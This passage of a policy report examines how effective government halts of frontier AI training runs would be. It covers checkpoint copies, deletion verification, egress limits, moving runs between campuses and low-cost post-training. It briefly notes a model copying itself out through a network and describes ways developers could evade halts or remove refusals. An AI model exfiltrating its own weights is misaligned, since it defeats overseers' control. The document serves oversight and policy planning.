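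A developer with the fast link and an hour's warning could therefore send out the full checkpoint a dozen times. If an order arrives in the morning but its restriction on copying takes effect that evening, copies may already have left the site. The restriction should start no later than when the developer learns of the halt.

### Why an unfinished model is already useful

A half-trained model works. It has learned from half of its data, and the developer can turn it into something close to a finished base model with little or no further computation.

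The learning rate determines how far each adjustment moves the weights. A high rate helps the model learn quickly but leaves the weights fluctuating around good values, while a low rate lets them settle. Many developers used to lower the rate gradually over the whole run, following a curve called a cosine schedule. They had to fix the length of the run in advance, and a model stopped halfway performed worse than one whose schedule was planned to end at that point. Llama 3's main pretraining used a cosine schedule. The alternative is to hold the rate constant and lower it only in a short final phase called the cool-down.

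Hägele and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, tested how much of the benefit comes from that last phase. They trained a model with 210 million weights at a constant learning rate, then lowered the rate to zero over the final 20% of steps (the cool-down). This method matched the best cosine schedule almost exactly at several run lengths. In a longer run of 200,000 steps, a cool-down of 10,000 steps, or 5%, nearly matched it. They also trained a model with one billion weights on 100 billion tokens (word fragments). Its average score on common benchmarks was 46.26 with the cosine schedule, and 46.20 and 46.23 with two versions of the 20% cool-down.

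Their most important finding for a halt is that the cool-down can start from any checkpoint. In one experiment, they applied it every 20,000 steps along a single run and got a series of usable models. If officials halted a 100-day run on day 60, a cool-down that made up 5 to 20% of the shortened run would take another 3 to 15 days on the same number of chips. The result would be roughly the model the developer would have had if it had planned a shorter run from the start.

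These were small models by frontier standards, and the largest, with eight billion weights, had only a short run. But developers have since built much larger models on similar principles, and some developers no longer need a cool-down. They instead average the weights of several recent checkpoints, which cancels out much of the jitter. *WSM* (2025) shows mathematically why an average can approximate a falling learning rate. The developers of Ling-1T, a Chinese model with one trillion weights, used this method. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) explains that they kept the learning rate constant to the end of pretraining, which covered more than 20 trillion tokens, and then averaged checkpoints.

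The evidence is less settled on how closely averaging matches a real cool-down. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging helped a lot but did not fully match one. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a more favourable result. The researchers split a run into two branches and trained each on another 250 billion tokens, one at a constant learning rate and the other with a cool-down. Averaged checkpoints from the constant-rate branch matched the cooled-down model. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that merging checkpoints of Nvidia's model of the same name raised the average score on 12 benchmarks by 2 to 4 points while the rate was constant. The benefit shrank during the cool-down, but Nvidia still chose a merged checkpoint as its final base model.

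Averaging checkpoints takes very little computing compared with training. Someone with a few recent checkpoints could do it on a few ordinary servers after the site shuts down. An order that forbids only "training" might not cover averaging, so it should also forbid combining checkpoints. Tests on a raw checkpoint from the middle of a run can also understate how dangerous the halted model is, because a cool-down or averaging could make it more capable.

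The result would still be a base model, meaning one that has yet to go through post-training.

### Who holds copies

The number of copies grows as a model moves from pretraining towards release. By the end, the training campus may hold a small part of them. These are the usual holders:

- **Training machines.** Every group of chips that holds a full set of weights has a copy in memory while the run is active. Local drives may hold checkpoints after it stops.
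- **Shared storage.** This contains the recent checkpoints, and often many old ones. Meta's system for Llama 3 had 240 petabytes, enough for about 17,000 checkpoints of 14 TB if it held nothing else.
- **Test teams.** They measure the model's progress during pretraining and may copy checkpoints to other machines to do so. Some teams run a separate cool-down for each test, which creates a further model.
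- **Post-training teams.** Meta put Llama 3 through six rounds of post-training. It also averaged models from experiments with different data and settings, so the company had many variants of the same model.
- **Machines that generate attempts in reinforcement learning.** They need only the weights, without the optimizer state, and may be at another campus.
- **Serving clusters.** They run the model for customers or for the developer's own staff.
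- **Cloud partners.** If another company sells access to the model, its data centers may hold the weights as well, under whatever protections the contract requires.

Outside testers usually access a model through an online interface and hold no weights, though some arrangements may differ. The developer's inventory should cover each kind of holder and date every copy. It should also include fine-tuned variants, which retain nearly everything the original model learned.

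### Whether anyone can prove that the copies are gone

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that nobody can verify that a model's weights have been deleted, a step that might seem to make a halt permanent. Barnett asks how one government could prove to another that a catastrophically dangerous model no longer exists. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strict limits on AI development.

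Barnett first argues that weights are easy to copy. The weights of the largest openly downloadable models take up around 1 TB, and ordinary training spreads copies over many chips and checkpoints. Tamper-proof logs would record normal copying, but an attacker might still extract the weights through a side channel, for example by measuring a chip's electrical activity. The developer could do this more easily than an outsider because it controls the hardware. Someone may also have taken a copy before monitoring began. Barnett therefore calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem" and concludes that governments should prevent such models from being created. If one does exist, he wants them to monitor at least the developer's inference and to watch for weights leaving.

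An inspector can confirm that a particular file is gone but cannot show that nobody has another copy. This argument does not depend on the side-channel attack, which seems to be its weakest part, at least against a model with a trillion weights, because anyone with that much access to the hardware would usually find it easier to copy a file.

But Barnett sets a very high standard of proof. A rival state may need near-certainty for many years, but an official who halts a domestic run may only need the developer not to use its copies for six weeks. A measure that makes copying slow, risky or easy to detect would help with that. How well the available measures work depends on who they have to stop.

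**An access freeze** changes the permissions on the storage system so that no person or program can read the checkpoints. If the developer is honest, this does nearly everything an official needs. It prevents an automatic restart from loading the latest copy and stops a team that hasn't heard of the order from continuing its tests. It also stops a thief who has stolen an employee's password. But a dishonest developer can lift the freeze as easily as it imposed it, unless someone outside the company controls the administrator accounts. A freeze also doesn't affect copies on drives outside the storage system.

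**Revoking the decryption key** for encrypted files makes every copy that uses it unreadable, including forgotten backups, copies stored in other regions and copies stolen without the key. Machines that have already loaded the weights can keep running them, so somebody has to stop those machines too. A dishonest developer may also have kept a second key or an unencrypted copy. The best protection is to split the key between the developer and an outside party before training begins, so that neither can open a checkpoint alone. Even then, the developer's chips must work on readable weights during the run, so the developer could copy them at that point.

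**Limits on outgoing data** work because the files are large. At 100 megabits per second, 2 TB of weights would take about 44 hours to leave and a full checkpoint about 13 days. That gives guards time to notice a thief or a model that is copying itself, and a campus that only trains models has little reason to send data out faster. The limit is much less practical if the campus also serves customers or exchanges training data with other sites. It also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive, since a pocket-sized one can hold 2 TB. Stopping a dishonest developer requires network equipment that the developer does not control and a search of whatever leaves the building.

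Logs can show who read which file and where it went, but they do not stop anyone from copying it. An honest developer needs them to find its own copies. A thief leaves traces in the logs, but a skilled one can erase those traces, and so can a dishonest developer that runs the logging system. If the system sends each entry immediately to an outside party, neither can remove it later. Such logs also make lying riskier, because an employee who made a secret copy would have to explain any gap in the record.

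Together, these measures can work well if the developer is honest. They are also useful against a thief until he has the weights in readable form. If the developer is dishonest, they are reliable only to the extent that somebody else controlled the keys, network equipment and logs before the order arrived. An official who distrusts the developer and has no such controls in place should assume that copies remain and concentrate on the chips that could run or train them.

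Deleting old checkpoints still helps because it leaves fewer copies to steal. But investigators need the version involved in an incident, and deleting it would violate the preservation duty in H.R. 9917 if that bill became law. A sensible compromise is to keep two or three encrypted copies on disconnected drives, with the key split between the developer and the government, and to delete the rest. This can't satisfy Barnett's standard of proof, but it makes theft much less likely while the authorities decide what to do.

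### When no usable copy exists elsewhere

All of this changes if the only copies are inside the halted campus. This is most likely during pretraining, before other teams need the model. It could happen with a design like ByteDance's, in which the checkpoints are stored in the training machines. A developer that isolates a sensitive run to prevent theft, as Anthropic does with some of its models, may also end up with all its checkpoints in one place.

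If the only copies of the weights are at the site, a halt is a powerful measure, provided that it covers the drives as well as the chips. The developer can't reach the model as long as the power stays off and guards prevent anyone from removing equipment. The developer still has its program, training data and records of which settings worked, so a second attempt would involve fewer mistakes. But it would have to repeat the computation, which for a model halted on day 60 would take about 60 days on a similar number of chips.

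The loss is smaller if an older copy is stored elsewhere. Suppose a test team at another campus received a checkpoint on day 40. The developer can continue from there, losing 20 days of training plus the time needed to find other hardware. The training lost equals the age of the newest usable checkpoint that the developer can still reach. An official deciding whether to halt one site should ask for the date of that checkpoint before almost anything else.

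A halt of this kind is also easy to reverse. The model is intact on the drives, so if the danger turns out to be a false alarm, the developer can resume training within minutes of regaining the campus. An order to delete the checkpoints would remove that advantage.

Governments could prepare for a halt by requiring developers to keep every readable checkpoint from the riskiest runs at one campus. Developers could fairly object that a fire or flood might then destroy months of work worth hundreds of millions of dollars. An encrypted backup at a second site would protect that work, and if someone other than the developer held the only key, a halt at the first campus would still keep the model out of use.

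## Resuming the run at another campus

A checkpoint stored elsewhere is useful only if the developer has chips to load it onto. The delay from a site halt therefore depends mostly on the developer's other campuses, and can last from a few days to the whole length of the halt. A run that used only the halted campus has to move, but one that already used several campuses can sometimes continue at the others.

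### Moving a run from the halted campus

Finding available chips is usually the hardest part. Chips are too expensive to leave idle, so those at the developer's other campuses are already serving customers, running experiments or producing training data, and the developer has to displace some of that work. Pausing experiments only slows later research, but taking chips away from paying customers loses revenue and may break contracts. To rent chips instead, the developer has to find an owner with tens of thousands in one block and agree on terms.

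Some owners have made it easier to move work between campuses. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a dedicated network that connects the company's Fairwater campuses in Georgia and Wisconsin to its older supercomputers, so that the company can reassign jobs among them. But the purpose is to keep every chip busy, so a run moved from a halted campus would still have to displace other work. The run would need to replace only the chips it was using, which may be a fraction of those at the halted campus.

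Copying the checkpoint takes minutes over a fast link, but copying the training data can take longer. Twenty trillion tokens at 4 bytes each take up 80 TB, which a 400-gigabit-per-second link can transfer in under half an hour. A collection of images and video might fill 10,000 TB and take more than two days. Many developers will have a second copy in cloud storage and can skip this step. If the only prepared copy is on drives that the halt order covers, the developer has to filter and arrange the raw data again. The developer also can't resume from the same point in the data, because the position recorded in the checkpoint refers to particular files in a particular order.

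Next, engineers have to divide the model among the new machines. A frontier model is too big for one chip, so they assign different layers to different chips, split single layers across several chips, or do both. The best division depends on how much memory each chip has and which chips share the fastest connections. A Fairwater rack links 72 chips with these fast connections, while many older Nvidia servers link eight, so a division that suits one may run badly on the other. Checkpoint software can often split the saved files to fit a new division automatically, but finding a division that runs fast usually takes some trial and error.

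Resuming the run is harder if the new campus uses chips from a different maker. Amazon's New Carlisle campus uses the company's own Trainium chips and Colossus 2 uses Nvidia's, and low-level programs written for one do not work on the other. Anthropic uses both campuses and presumably has software for both kinds of chip. But software that has been used on a chip only to serve customers or run small experiments may fail in new ways when used to train a frontier model.

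The last step is to test the moved run. It will not repeat the old one exactly, because rounding varies with the type of chip and how the work is divided among chips. Engineers can start from an older checkpoint, train for a few hundred steps, and compare the model's errors with the original log. At 20 seconds a step, 300 steps take an hour and 40 minutes. Engineers also need to find faulty chips, especially those that give wrong answers without crashing, because these can damage the model for days before anyone notices. A developer in a hurry could skip most of these checks and accept the risk.

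A well-prepared developer might finish all these steps in a day or two if the other campus is identical, empty and already used for similar jobs. If its chips are unfamiliar, the steps could take several weeks. Both estimates are rough, and the calculations at the end of this section assume seven days, which falls between them.

### When the run already spans several campuses

Some developers have already trained one model at several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples, though the distances between the sites are not public. The paper calls training "distributed" if one organisation coordinates the sites, and "decentralised" if volunteers or small firms pool machines with nobody in charge. Other writers call both "decentralised". The difference matters for a halt because a distributed run still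 has a developer who can stop every site with one command.

Data parallelism is the simplest way to spread a run over distant sites. Each campus holds a complete copy of the model. At every training step, each campus receives a share of the data and calculates how that share would change the weights. The campuses exchange these results, average them, and all make the same change, so their copies stay identical.

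If one campus shuts down, the others soon stop too, because they are waiting for its results. Google Cloud warns that a single stalled instance can stop an entire job of this kind. But each remaining campus still has the whole model in memory, so engineers can tell the software to continue without the missing campus, and some newer systems drop failed machines automatically. The run then continues more slowly, with almost no lost work. An official who saw the idle chips before the run resumed might wrongly conclude that the halt had worked everywhere. If the developer had instead put different layers at different campuses, the remaining campuses would hold only part of the model, and engineers would need a checkpoint and would have to divide the layers again.

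Data parallelism needs very fast links. For a model with a trillion weights, each exchange of results takes as long as copying the weights, which is 40 seconds at 400 gigabits per second. If a step takes 20 seconds of computing and the chips wait during the exchange, they work only a third of the time. A developer can build faster links, overlap the exchange with computing, or exchange results less often.

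### Exchanging updates rarely

DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", is a method that researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. Each site starts from the same weights and trains alone for a set number of steps. The sites then compare how far they have moved. If θ stands for the shared weights at the start, θ₁ to θ_M for the weights at each of M sites afterwards, the average change is

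average change = [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ_M)] / M

DiLoCo passes this change to a second optimizer, which moves the weights further when successive exchanges push them in the same direction. All sites then copy the new weights and start again. Subtracting the change directly from θ would give the plain average of the sites' models. If a weight starts at 1.00 and two sites move it to 1.10 and 1.06, the average is 1.08. The researchers found that using the second optimizer produced a much better model than plain averaging.

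Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that sites could train alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss in quality. In the example above, 500 steps take nearly three hours and the exchange still takes 40 seconds, so the chips would be waiting less than 1% of the time. If a halt removed a site just before an exchange, the run would lose only that site's work from the last three hours.

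Epoch AI cites results in which using this method to go from one group of chips to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the training compute, so the developer would need 1.5 times as much compute for the same result. Later work at Google suggests that the loss can be much smaller.

### Google's tests of Decoupled DiLoCo

In the original DiLoCo, the sites wait for one another at each exchange, so a missing site stops the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) removes that wait. The method divides the chips into groups called learners, each with its own copy of the model, and divides the model into 24 fragments. At every step, the learners send one fragment to a central program, the syncer. The syncer needs only one learner to respond, but it waits briefly for others and combines what arrives, giving more weight to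 learners that have processed more data. It then sends the result back while the learners keep training.

If a learner disappears, the others continue without it. A returning or newly added learner copies the current weights and optimizer state from a healthy one while the others keep training. This would also help a developer replace a halted campus, since the run could continue while a new site caught up.

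The team tested the method by simulating chip failures. They assumed each chip would fail about once a year, so a cluster of 1.2 million chips would average more than one failure a minute. Each failure temporarily removed a block of chips. With eight learners, the cluster spent 88% of its time on useful work. The comparison system spent 58%, because it could continue without the failed blocks but had to stop completely to rearrange itself first.

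The models performed about equally well. The researchers trained models with 5 billion weights on a trillion tokens, adjusting the amount of data per step to imitate the failures. Under the heaviest failures, the Decoupled DiLoCo model averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.6 on image tests, against 69.7 and 59.4 for the comparison model. Results were more mixed after light post-training. The score on one knowledge test fell from 21.4 for an ordinary model trained without failures to 18.3, while the score on a mathematics test rose from 23.8 to 28.7.

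Google's public announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), compares the 88% with 27% for conventional training, but the 27% is for a system that cannot continue without its failed chips. Large developers already have ways to work around failures, so the 58% is a better baseline for judging what the new method adds.

The same announcement reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions, using links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. According to the paper, the run used eight learners: three in the West, two in the South, two in the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. Training was about as fast as with all eight in one data center, while ordinary data parallelism over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower. Douillard and colleagues call that comparison "somewhat contrived", because a serious project would arrange faster links in advance.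 They report the speed of this run but no test scores for the finished model.

Neither account reports switching off a region during the run. The announcement says that training continued after the loss of entire learners in other tests, but a region can contain several learners, and losing the West would have removed three of the eight at once. The closest evidence comes from an experiment with a model of 2 billion weights, in which the number of learners rose from 4 to as many as 16 and fell back again, to simulate spare chips being available only at night. The test scores hardly changed, but those departures were planned and the original four learners stayed throughout.

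A halt could also affect the syncer. The design runs it on ordinary processors, which fail less often than AI chips, and keeps its parts running when learners drop out. But if all of those parts were at the halted campus, the remaining learners could no longer combine their work, and the developer would probably have to restart the syncer elsewhere from a checkpoint. An order to halt this kind of run should therefore cover the syncer as well as the chips.

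Scale is the main reason for caution. Training takes roughly six FLOP per weight per token, so the model with 5 billion weights took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. Epoch AI's figures imply about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, a frontier model of 2025, or around 17,000 times as much. The failure tests simulated a million chips, but the real experiments used on the order of a thousand. The method may well work at frontier scale, and Douillard and colleagues found that it compared better as models and datasets grew. Still, a developer who had never used it would take a large risk by switching to it in the middle of an important run.

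### What the large companies are building

Google and Microsoft both advertise networks for training across sites. Google Cloud says it can connect 134,000 TPUs, Google's own AI chips, within one data center, and can join more than a million across several sites into one training cluster. An official can learn from this what the network can connect, but not whether a particular model was trained on it.

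Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* is more explicit about the purpose, which Alistair Speirs, a general manager at the company, describes as "a network of sites supporting that one job". Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of its cloud business, says training the newest models takes multiple data centers. The company has laid or acquired 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber for the network. Neither of Microsoft's documents names a model trained across the two Fairwater campuses, and Russinovich says hardly anyone had needed to train across regions before.

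Microsoft also omitted on-site generation and backup batteries for the AI chips in Atlanta, because the grid there is reliable. If grid power were cut, the campus would therefore drop out of a shared run almost immediately. The Wisconsin campus could then continue alone if it had a complete copy of the model.

A larger version is technically possible, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* The study describes a 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, near gas power plants with spare capacity. A 4,800 km fiber network would connect the sites. The model would have 72 trillion weights, and the run would use about 100 times as much compute as training Grok 4 did.

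The study uses ordinary data parallelism, so the sites have to exchange results at every step. It works out whether they can do this fast enough:

1. The run covers 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion, which makes about 1.8 million steps. To finish in 100 days, each step can take about 4.8 seconds.
2. The authors allow a quarter of a second for each exchange, about 5% of the computing time.
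3. Light needs about 24 milliseconds to travel the 4,800 km of fiber.
4. Sending results for 72 trillion weights at 6 petabits (6 million gigabits) per second takes about another 200 milliseconds, so the exchange just fits.

Even if the chips sat idle during the exchanges, the run would take at most five days longer than at a single site. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the data centers' construction cost excluding chips.

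Halting one site would do very little to stop such a run. If the sites were equal and one stopped on day 60, the other 22 would need just under 42 days to do the remaining 40 days of work. Losing even the largest site, at about 800 megawatts, would add only three and a half days. The developer would also need spare fiber paths to route traffic around the missing site.

### Why single campuses remain attractive

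Despite this result, Epoch AI expects companies to prefer large single campuses and to spread a run across sites mainly when no single place can supply enough power. Long links add places where a run can fail and make it harder to save checkpoints and schedule work. Building at many sites also means dealing with many local authorities. A future training method might need constant communication among all the chips, which only a single campus could provide.

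Developers can still do very large training runs at a single site the size of Colossus 2 or New Carlisle, both of which are now operating. Halting the site of such a run forces the developer to move the run to another campus. Site halts will become less useful if the largest runs outgrow single campuses, as Microsoft expects.

Runs spread over several campuses also remain fairly easy to find. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* cites the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who think only about a dozen companies own enough data centers for a frontier run. The buildings are large, and officials can trace the construction needed for new fiber routes between them. However, reinforcement learning needs less communication and may be harder to trace, according to the article.

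Kryś and colleagues worry more about a developer that deliberately hides a run. It could split the run into smaller jobs at different cloud companies, none of which would see the whole run. Low-communication training makes this easier because the jobs would exchange data only occasionally. INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights that contributors trained over the internet, exchanged updates once every 38 minutes. Cloud companies would probably have to compare records to detect the pattern. The risk is real for smaller runs, but continuing a halted frontier run this way would require renting a very large number of chips at short notice, and several companies would see unusual orders at the same time.

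Volunteer networks cannot yet replace a frontier campus. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest active one ran at about 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, roughly 300 times slower than a frontier data center. At that speed, the last 40% of a run the size of Grok 4's would take about seven years. The largest runs on these networks had been growing about twentyfold a year, so the seven-year estimate will go out of date quickly, but Epoch AI did not expect them to catch up with the frontier this decade.

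### The delay to a 100-day run

Suppose a run would take 100 days without interruption, and a halt stops it on day 60. Forty days of work remain at the original speed. The delay is

delay = waiting time + (remaining work + lost work) / new speed − remaining work

Times and amounts of work are in days, and the new speed is a fraction of the old one. If 40 days of work remain, the developer has a recent checkpoint, and an equal campus is ready after seven days, the delay is 7 + 40/1 − 40, or seven days. If the new campus is half as fast, the remaining work takes 80 days and the delay is 47 days.

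| Situation after the halt | Waiting time (days) | New speed | Delay (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal campus available after a week | 7 | 100% | 7 |
| Equal campus after a week, but newest usable checkpoint from day 40 | 7 | 100% | 27 |
| Campus half as fast available after a week | 7 | 50% | 47 |
| Run split evenly over two campuses, one halted | 0 | 50% | 40 |
| Run split evenly over 23 campuses, one halted | 0 | 96% | 2 |
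| No other campus, site reopens after 90 days | 90 | 100% | 90 |

The row with two campuses applies only if the developer never replaces the lost half. If it finds equal chips after a week, the surviving campus will have done three and a half days of work by then, so the total delay will be three and a half days. The developer might instead have to use scattered chips and a method that needs 1.5 times the compute. If those chips together matched the old campus's computing power and were ready after a week, the remaining work would take 60 days and the delay would be 27 days.

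A developer can get around a temporary order that applies to one site even if its replacement campus is slower. With the half-speed campus, it finishes the run 87 days after the halt, three days before a 90-day order expires. Waiting for the original campus to reopen would have taken 130 days in total. The developer can also get a weaker model sooner. A cool-down from the day-60 checkpoint takes at least three days at the original speed, or six at half speed, so the developer could have a usable base model as early as 13 days after the halt.

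The delay is longest when the developer has no spare campus, which may be common for the largest runs. By the rough figures given earlier, Abilene has about 60% of OpenAI's capacity. If a run that used the whole campus were halted, OpenAI's other chips together could continue it at about two-thirds of the speed, but only if the company cut off every customer. If OpenAI kept half of those chips for customers and resumed the run on the other half after a week, the remaining 40 days of work would take about 120, and the run would finish 87 days late. OpenAI would also have to train across several campuses at once, which could slow the run further.

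If a run is halted for weeks or months, a developer can't build a replacement campus before the halt ends. Epoch AI reports that requests to connect 200 MW or more to the US grid take over 55 months to process. Some companies have started sooner by generating their own power, but they still have to put up buildings and obtain chips. The run stays stopped for as long as the order lasts unless a new campus is already nearly complete or a competitor rents out one of its own.

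## Post-training on smaller clusters

A developer that can't find another campus for an interrupted pretraining run may still have a model to post-train. A cool-down or an average of checkpoints can turn the unfinished run into a usable base model, and the developer probably has finished base models from earlier runs. Post-training one of these may take only a few hundred or a few thousand chips. Sceptics of site halts therefore argue that a developer can add a dangerous capability after pretraining, using far less compute than pretraining requires.

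Published costs up to early 2025 support the view that post-training can run on smaller clusters. Since then, some developers have expanded reinforcement learning so much that it may need a large campus of its own. If it does, halting work at one site can stop post-training as well.

### What each method changes

Fine-tuning on a few thousand chosen examples mostly teaches a model how to use what it already knows, such as when to reason at length and which requests to refuse. Someone can also fine-tune the model to stop refusing those requests.

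In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi describes training in which the model makes 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks per step, or about 25,000 in all. After grading, the software discards any group of 16 in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails, because there is no difference to learn from.

The base model therefore has to succeed occasionally before reinforcement learning can help. If it solves a task once in 100 attempts, about 15% of groups contain a success. At once in 10,000 attempts, only about one group in 600 does, and nearly all the computing is wasted. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested the role of pretraining with chess, where software can check every move, and found that more pretraining kept raising the chance that at least one of many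 attempts would succeed. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) compared models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights on mathematics, and the larger ones did better with the same amount of reinforcement learning. A halt early in pretraining therefore also limits what post-training can achieve.

Giving a model tools does not change its weights. A program around the model, often called a harness, passes the model's commands to a terminal or a browser and returns the results. A model that can suggest how to attack a piece of software becomes more dangerous when it can run that software and check whether it crashes. Adding tools requires only inference, so an order that forbids training does not prevent it.

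All three methods need the weights but not the optimizer state. Xiaomi switched to a different optimizer after pretraining and saw no sudden worsening, although earlier research had found that such a switch can harm a model. A company can also start from weights that someone else trained. Cursor, which makes programming software, started from Kimi K2.5, whose weights the Chinese developer Moonshot had published. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor trained the model further on code and then applied reinforcement learning.

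A thief with stolen weights could do the same. Barnett and colleagues list models that resist dangerous fine-tuning as a possible safeguard, but give the idea their lowest readiness rating, which means it has no working prototypes.

### What DeepSeek's reasoning model cost

DeepSeek published the costs of both stages for its reasoning model R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the base model's pretraining at 2,664,000 chip-hours, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, over slightly less than two months. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports three later costs:

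- about 198 hours on 512 H800 chips to train R1-Zero, an experimental version, which comes to 101,000 chip-hours;
- about 80 hours on the same number of chips to train R1 itself, or 41,000 chip-hours;
- 5,000 chip-hours to produce examples for fine-tuning.

The total is about 147,000 chip-hours, or 5.5% of pretraining. At $2 per chip-hour, that is roughly $300,000, compared with $5.3 million for pretraining. The 512 chips fit into 64 servers and would draw perhaps a megawatt, too little to stand out at a large data center. If officials had halted DeepSeek's main cluster the day after pretraining ended, the company could have made R1 almost anywhere, provided it still had the pretrained weights.

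Epoch AI estimated a much higher share for R1's reinforcement learning, about 6 × 10^23 FLOP or 20% of pretraining. That is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's own figures, because even at their full rated speed in the usual 16-bit format, the chips could have performed only about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in the reported time.

Some reasoning models needed even less. Epoch AI calculates that reinforcement learning for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra took under 1% of the compute used to pretrain its original base model, and that the figure for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning was under 0.01%. But both developers had first fine-tuned their models on examples of reasoning, many of which came from other reasoning models, so part of the result depended on the earlier training of those models. A developer whose new run has been halted can use the same method if it has a capable older model to generate the examples.

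The cost of a final run also leaves out the experiments before it. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents the development of an open 32-billion-weight model, puts post-training at about nine days. Engineers ran each stage several times with different settings, because the theory of post-training is less developed than that of pretraining. A developer that moves to a smaller cluster can skip most of those trials only if it already has a proven method.

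### The compute-equivalent gain

Before reasoning models appeared, Davidson, Denain, Villalobos and Bas tried to express all such improvements in one unit, the "compute-equivalent gain", in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the technique. If a model with a search tool scores as well as a plain model trained with five times the compute, the tool's gain is 5.

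"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" (2023) surveyed techniques including tools, better prompts, fine-tuning data, and ways to choose the best of several answers. Most improved benchmark performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Taken literally, a fivefold gain would more than make up for losing the last 40% of a pretraining run.

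Post-training gains don't cancel the effect of a halt on what the developer could eventually have built, because it could have applied the same techniques to the finished model. Each gain also applies to a particular benchmark. A calculator, for example, helps far more with arithmetic than with planning an attack. The gains from several techniques don't simply multiply. Still, the estimates show why testing a model without these techniques can badly understate what its owner could soon do with it.

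Later research has concentrated on how performance rises with the amount of reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 chip-hours to compare methods. They found that success on held-out problems follows an S-shaped curve:

gain = maximum gain / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here *C* is the compute spent so far, *C_mid* is the amount that brings half of the maximum gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. If *B* is 1, a run reaches 75% of the maximum gain after using three times *C_mid* and 90% after using nine times *C_mid*. Halting a run that late prevents little further improvement from the same method.

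Khatri and colleagues also fitted the curve to the first half of a run of 100,000 chip-hours and closely predicted the second half. A developer that tracks its run this way could tell an official roughly how much the remaining training would improve the model. The main experiments used a model with eight billion weights on mathematics problems, so forecasts for frontier models and for dangerous tasks are less certain. The curve's maximum can also change with the training method. One correction to numerical precision raised it from 52% to 61% of problems solved, so a developer with idle chips might still improve its next run by finding a better method.

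Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses OpenAI's benchmark results to compare reinforcement learning with inference, or letting a model think longer. It finds that matching the gain from 100 times more inference typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. If the relation also holds over smaller ranges, a developer that could not increase its reinforcement learning a hundredfold could get a similar gain by using ten times as much inference on each task. It would need that extra inference every time it used the model, which is tolerable for a few important tasks but expensive for millions of customers.

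### When reinforcement learning approaches the size of pretraining

Ord thinks the large early gains were possible because developers had started out spending very little. Amodei made a similar point in a January 2025 essay that Epoch AI quotes. He wrote that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million on reinforcement learning was then enough for huge gains, but that companies were working to raise spending to hundreds of millions and billions. At $2 per chip-hour, $1 billion would occupy 100,000 chips for about 208 days.

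OpenAI increased its post-training compute about tenfold between o1 and o3, which it released four months apart. Epoch AI calculated in 2025 that, at this pace, post-training would probably use as much compute as the largest total training budgets by 2026, and its growth would then have to slow. Developers were already dividing their chips between pretraining and post-training. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because developers with limited capacity were getting better returns from post-training.

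xAI claimed to have reached this scale in July 2025. In announcing Grok 4, it said it had run reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on Colossus, then a cluster of 200,000 chips. Outsiders have only the company's word for this, though Khatri and colleagues also describe the increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4 as similar to OpenAI's.

Cursor has published the highest share. According to its product page for Composer 2.5, a model from May 2026, 85% of the model's compute went into additional training and reinforcement learning. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* states that the model starts from the same Kimi K2.5 weights as Composer 2. If the other 15% was Moonshot's original training, the later stages used almost six times as much compute. But they include further pretraining on code, and Cursor does not say how much of the compute that took. A company that starts from somebody else's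 free model will also tend to have a high share.

Xiaomi's figures from October 2026 are lower. It spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its larger model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, but does not give the cost of pretraining. The model uses 42 billion weights for each token and trained on 30 trillion tokens, which implies about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP. At $2 per chip-hour and the chip efficiency that Epoch AI assumes for pretraining, that would cost roughly $12 million to $28 million, so reinforcement learning cost about 10 to 20% as much.

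| Model | What the figure covers | Size relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (2025) | Reinforcement learning | Under 1% of compute |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning data | 5.5% of chip-hours |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (2026) | Reinforcement learning | About 10–20% of cost (estimate) |
| Composer 2.5 (2026) | All training after Kimi K2.5 | About 570% of compute |

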